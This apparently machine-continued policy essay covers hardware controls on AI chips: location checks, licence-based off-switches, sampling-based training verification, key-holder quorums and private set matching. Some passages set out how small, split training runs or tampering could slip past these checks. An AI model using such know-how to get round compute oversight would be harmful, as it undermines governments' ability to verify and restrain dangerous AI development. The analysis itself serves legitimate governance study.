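Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, his version would have given exporters 180 days to add location checks to advanced chips and required them to report any that were diverted. A House committee approved its own version on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42–0 according to *UNANIMOUS*, from the office of the sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the new urgency to an indictment a week earlier that accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

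The committee's version is looser. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a security mechanism, and could accept inspections or company declarations instead of timed signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text requires only "periodic" inspections, so an owner who knew the date could move the chips beforehand. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but arms inspectors visit at short notice to prevent the same problem. The text Rehman quotes applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so a developer in Texas who bought chips from an American seller would have nothing to report.

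The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from its response times, starting with its Blackwell generation. This makes "infeasible" hard to defend, although software that customers install voluntarily doesn't have to withstand smugglers who tamper with the hardware.

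Congress had not settled the matter by late November 2026. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Negotiators were considering adding the Chip Security Act, and Rehman expected a final text in December.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, supports using timed signals to check chips' locations, followed by physical inspections of suspicious cases. It recommends that a certified independent body run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET expects the method to produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that it has significant shortcomings that policymakers have paid too little attention to.

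The proposals also worried the countries that buy the chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, replied publicly that its chips have no back doors or kill switches and shouldn't have any. He pointed to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages and that hardly anyone wanted. Customers who fear similar access may buy chips from another country, and American checks wouldn't cover those chips.

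### Chips that need permission to run

Offline licensing goes further than location checks because the chip stops working unless somebody keeps renewing its licence. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined the idea in 2024. The owner can carry the licence to the chip on a storage device, so the chip needs no internet connection. The chip has to stop by default because an "off" signal couldn't reach a stolen chip in a shielded basement.

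Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design:

1. A circuit in the chip produces a random number that it will use only once.
2. The owner sends the number to a licensing authority.
3. The authority signs the number with its private key. The signed number is the licence.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to the chip's allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance, and at zero the circuit blocks the part of the chip it controls.

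Petrie proposes putting thousands of these circuits in each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the rest. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The allowance could limit the size of a training run. At 40% of their rated speed, sixteen H100s perform about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP a week, so the authority would have to issue three weekly licences before they reached 10^22 FLOP, where the draft treaty's reporting duty begins. But the allowance shows only how much a chip computes, so the authority would need other evidence to tell whether the chip was training a language model or forecasting the weather. Petrie's design aims to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and it would not count as a failure of the design if an expert spent months unlocking the 32 chips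 of a two-node run.

Kulp and colleagues also examined selling chips in fixed sets. The chips in a set could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with any others, so nobody could combine many small purchases into a supercomputer. Training over the internet makes this approach much less effective. Each server in the Covenant-72B run downloaded data at only about 250 megabits per second on average. A limit strict enough to prevent such training would also hamper many ordinary uses, and the developer could respond by exchanging updates less often.

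| Mechanism | State in late 2026 | Chips already sold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timed location checks | Demonstrated on H100s; optional Nvidia software | Possible if the owner installs an update |
| Offline licensing | Designs for AI chips; similar licences exist for some other hardware | A weaker software version may be possible |
| Fixed sets | Proposal | Mostly no |

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* likewise expects location checks to be ready soon and some of the other mechanisms to take years of research. None of them would do much about the million or so existing chips that researchers can't trace, whose owners have little reason to install an update. To encourage manufacturers, a second report from CNAS (2024) suggests exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions.

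### Checking what the chips did

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the training itself in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). A chip's built-in software would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of the run. Inspectors would later collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training on a computer they trusted, to check whether the recorded training produced the fingerprinted weights. They would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large stock outside the system. Shavit deliberately excluded consumer devices from the proposal.

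Sampling works well for large runs. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and used 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the 1,000 is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 95%

If the run used only 32 chips, the chance would fall to 9%, and inspectors would have to check about 9,000 chips to raise it back to 95%.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, builds on this approach and describes six "layers" of verification between states that don't trust each other. Ideally, each layer could expose both false reports about known chips and the existence of hidden chips, so a violator would have to get past all six.

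| Layer | What inspectors rely on | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Researchers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Some connections are too hard to reach |
| Physical sensors | Power use and other measurements | Small jobs fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who choose to report | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
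| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Spying | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Old chips are the main obstacle to using built-in features. Baker and colleagues note that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion to replace. Taps and sensors could go onto existing machines, though a thorough system might need millions of them. Among the methods that rely on people, rewards for whistleblowers have wide support in Washington. The Senate unanimously passed its bill on smuggled chips, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office.

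All six layers are meant for runs that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s at 40% of their rated speed perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, six times the draft treaty's ban. Baker and colleagues say that leaving out small-scale computing could be an advantage, because it limits government overreach. It also means that these methods probably won't find a run split between two rooms with sixteen chips each. The human layers also depend on the run being large. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, any of whom might have talked, while a two-node run might need only a handful.

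*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says governments could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they make a serious effort. That seems plausible for the largest sites, but much of the equipment has yet to be tested by people trying to defeat it.

### Who could switch the chips off

CNAS imagines that a manufacturer or regulator would renew the licences. Petrie leaves the choice open, and mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. The choice matters because a government that controlled the licences could stop a university, a newspaper or another country's hospitals from using their own AI chips. I would count this as a turnkey risk, because it would give the government a ready-made means of coercion, which would grow stronger as more work came to depend on AI. It isn't surveillance in the usual sense, since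 the government wouldn't learn anything about the work done on the chips.

The danger exists even without bad intentions. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never work again. IAPS mentions "region locking", which disables a chip that can't prove where it is. With a location test that honest owners fail half the time, region locking would shut down many legal chips.

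Petrie suggests a quorum, in which several independent parties must sign each licence, to protect against a thief who steals one key. But because the chips stop by default, a group that wants to shut them down only has to refuse to sign. Suppose there are five key holders, and each has an independent 10% chance of being willing to abuse the system in a given way.

| Signatures needed | Chance that enough holders would license a forbidden run | Chance that enough holders would block a legal one |
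| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring every holder to sign lets any one of them switch off every chip. In an agreement that needed both American and Chinese signatures, either government could shut down the other's data centres by not signing. Requiring three of five signatures is a much better balance, provided the holders are independent. If one government appoints all five and they act together, the risk is 10% however many signatures are required.

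Baker and colleagues describe a gentler option, in which each country's own chips would issue its licences while foreign inspectors watched every request. The inspectors would find out about undeclared chips but couldn't veto their use. Forbidden runs would no longer be stopped automatically, so the inspectors' governments would have to rely on diplomacy or sanctions. This may be the only version that two rival states would both accept.

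*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes keeping the power to disable chips but making it harder to abuse. The designs would be public, and several parties would have to agree before the rules built into the chips could change. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) set a goal of having such devices ready by 2027.

### Learning the answer without seeing the data

Some of the same ideas could limit what officials learn about people. Andrew Trask and colleagues set out the principles in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). A sniffer dog at an airport is a familiar example of the idea, because it can signal that a suitcase contains explosives without anyone seeing the clothes. Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts:

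- **Input privacy:** people can contribute data to a calculation without revealing it to the others.
- **Output privacy:** nobody can work backwards from the result to the data.
- **Input verification:** the recipient can check that the data is genuine.
- **Output verification:** the recipient can check that the calculation was correct.
- **Flow governance:** no one party can change what the system is for.

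Parts of this already exist. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used protected hardware to conduct safety tests confidentially.

Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum applied similar thinking to police work in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (2014). Their example was two robbers who had held up rural banks in Arizona and Colorado. The FBI found them by collecting records from phone masts near several of the banks and looking for numbers that appeared repeatedly. The records held about 150,000 phone numbers, nearly all belonging to people who had nothing to do with the robberies.

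Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum showed how investigators could have found the matching numbers without reading the rest. In simplified form, software turns each record into a number x. Several agencies then scramble it in turn. Each raises it to its own secret power, divides by a large prime number p and keeps the remainder. With three agencies and secret powers a, b and c, the result is

x^(a × b × c) mod p

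The order in which the agencies apply their secret powers makes no difference. With x = 5, p = 23 and secret powers of 3 and 7, both orders give 14. The same phone number therefore ends up as the same scrambled value in every list, and the agencies can count the matches without knowing whose they are. If there are more matches than the warrant allows, they stop. Otherwise each agency removes its own layer of scrambling from the matching values only. An agency acting alone can't find the numbers by guessing, because scrambling a guess also requires all the secret powers.

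A search for hidden AI nodes could use the same method. In the electricity example, officials had to examine the chip purchases of all 130,900 flagged households to cut the list to 810 nodes and 1,300 innocent homes. With private matching, the power company, chip sellers and internet carriers would each supply a scrambled list. If the carriers' list of homes with large, regular uploads narrowed the search as well as the purchases did, the officials would learn

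729 nodes + 13 innocent homes = 742 addresses

and nothing about the other 130,000. The real result would probably be worse, since somebody who runs a legal AI business from home could appear on all three lists.

An official could also abuse the method by submitting a "list" with only one person's name on it. The result would show whether that person was on all the other lists. Someone independent, preferably a judge, would have to check where each list came from. The companies would also still hold their original, readable records.

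### What a government could undo

These safeguards limit what an operator who follows the rules can learn, but they do much less against a government that wants to change the rules. If it controls all the agencies in a matching system, it can make them combine their keys. It could also bypass the system with a law ordering the power company to hand over its customer records. With chip licences, it could replace the key holders, or threaten those within its borders.

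Defenders of structured transparency can reply that all this would be slow and visible. A government would have to pass laws, dismiss officials or put pressure on companies, and each step would give courts, journalists and voters a chance to object. Hardware adds a further delay, because Petrie's chips have the authority's public key wired into the circuit and a new government couldn't simply install its own. It would need the matching private keys, some of which might be in countries that refused to help.

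I find this reply convincing when the key holders are in different countries and have conflicting interests. It is weaker when one government appoints them all, particularly if it can order them to keep quiet. American phone companies kept quiet for years while they passed records to the NSA. In a country without independent courts or newspapers, people might see the change coming and still be unable to prevent it.

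Collecting less information is more reliable, because no later law can recover information that nobody recorded. If the only record of a chip is that it was within 1,500 km of Frankfurt, a new government can't use that record to find the owner's house.
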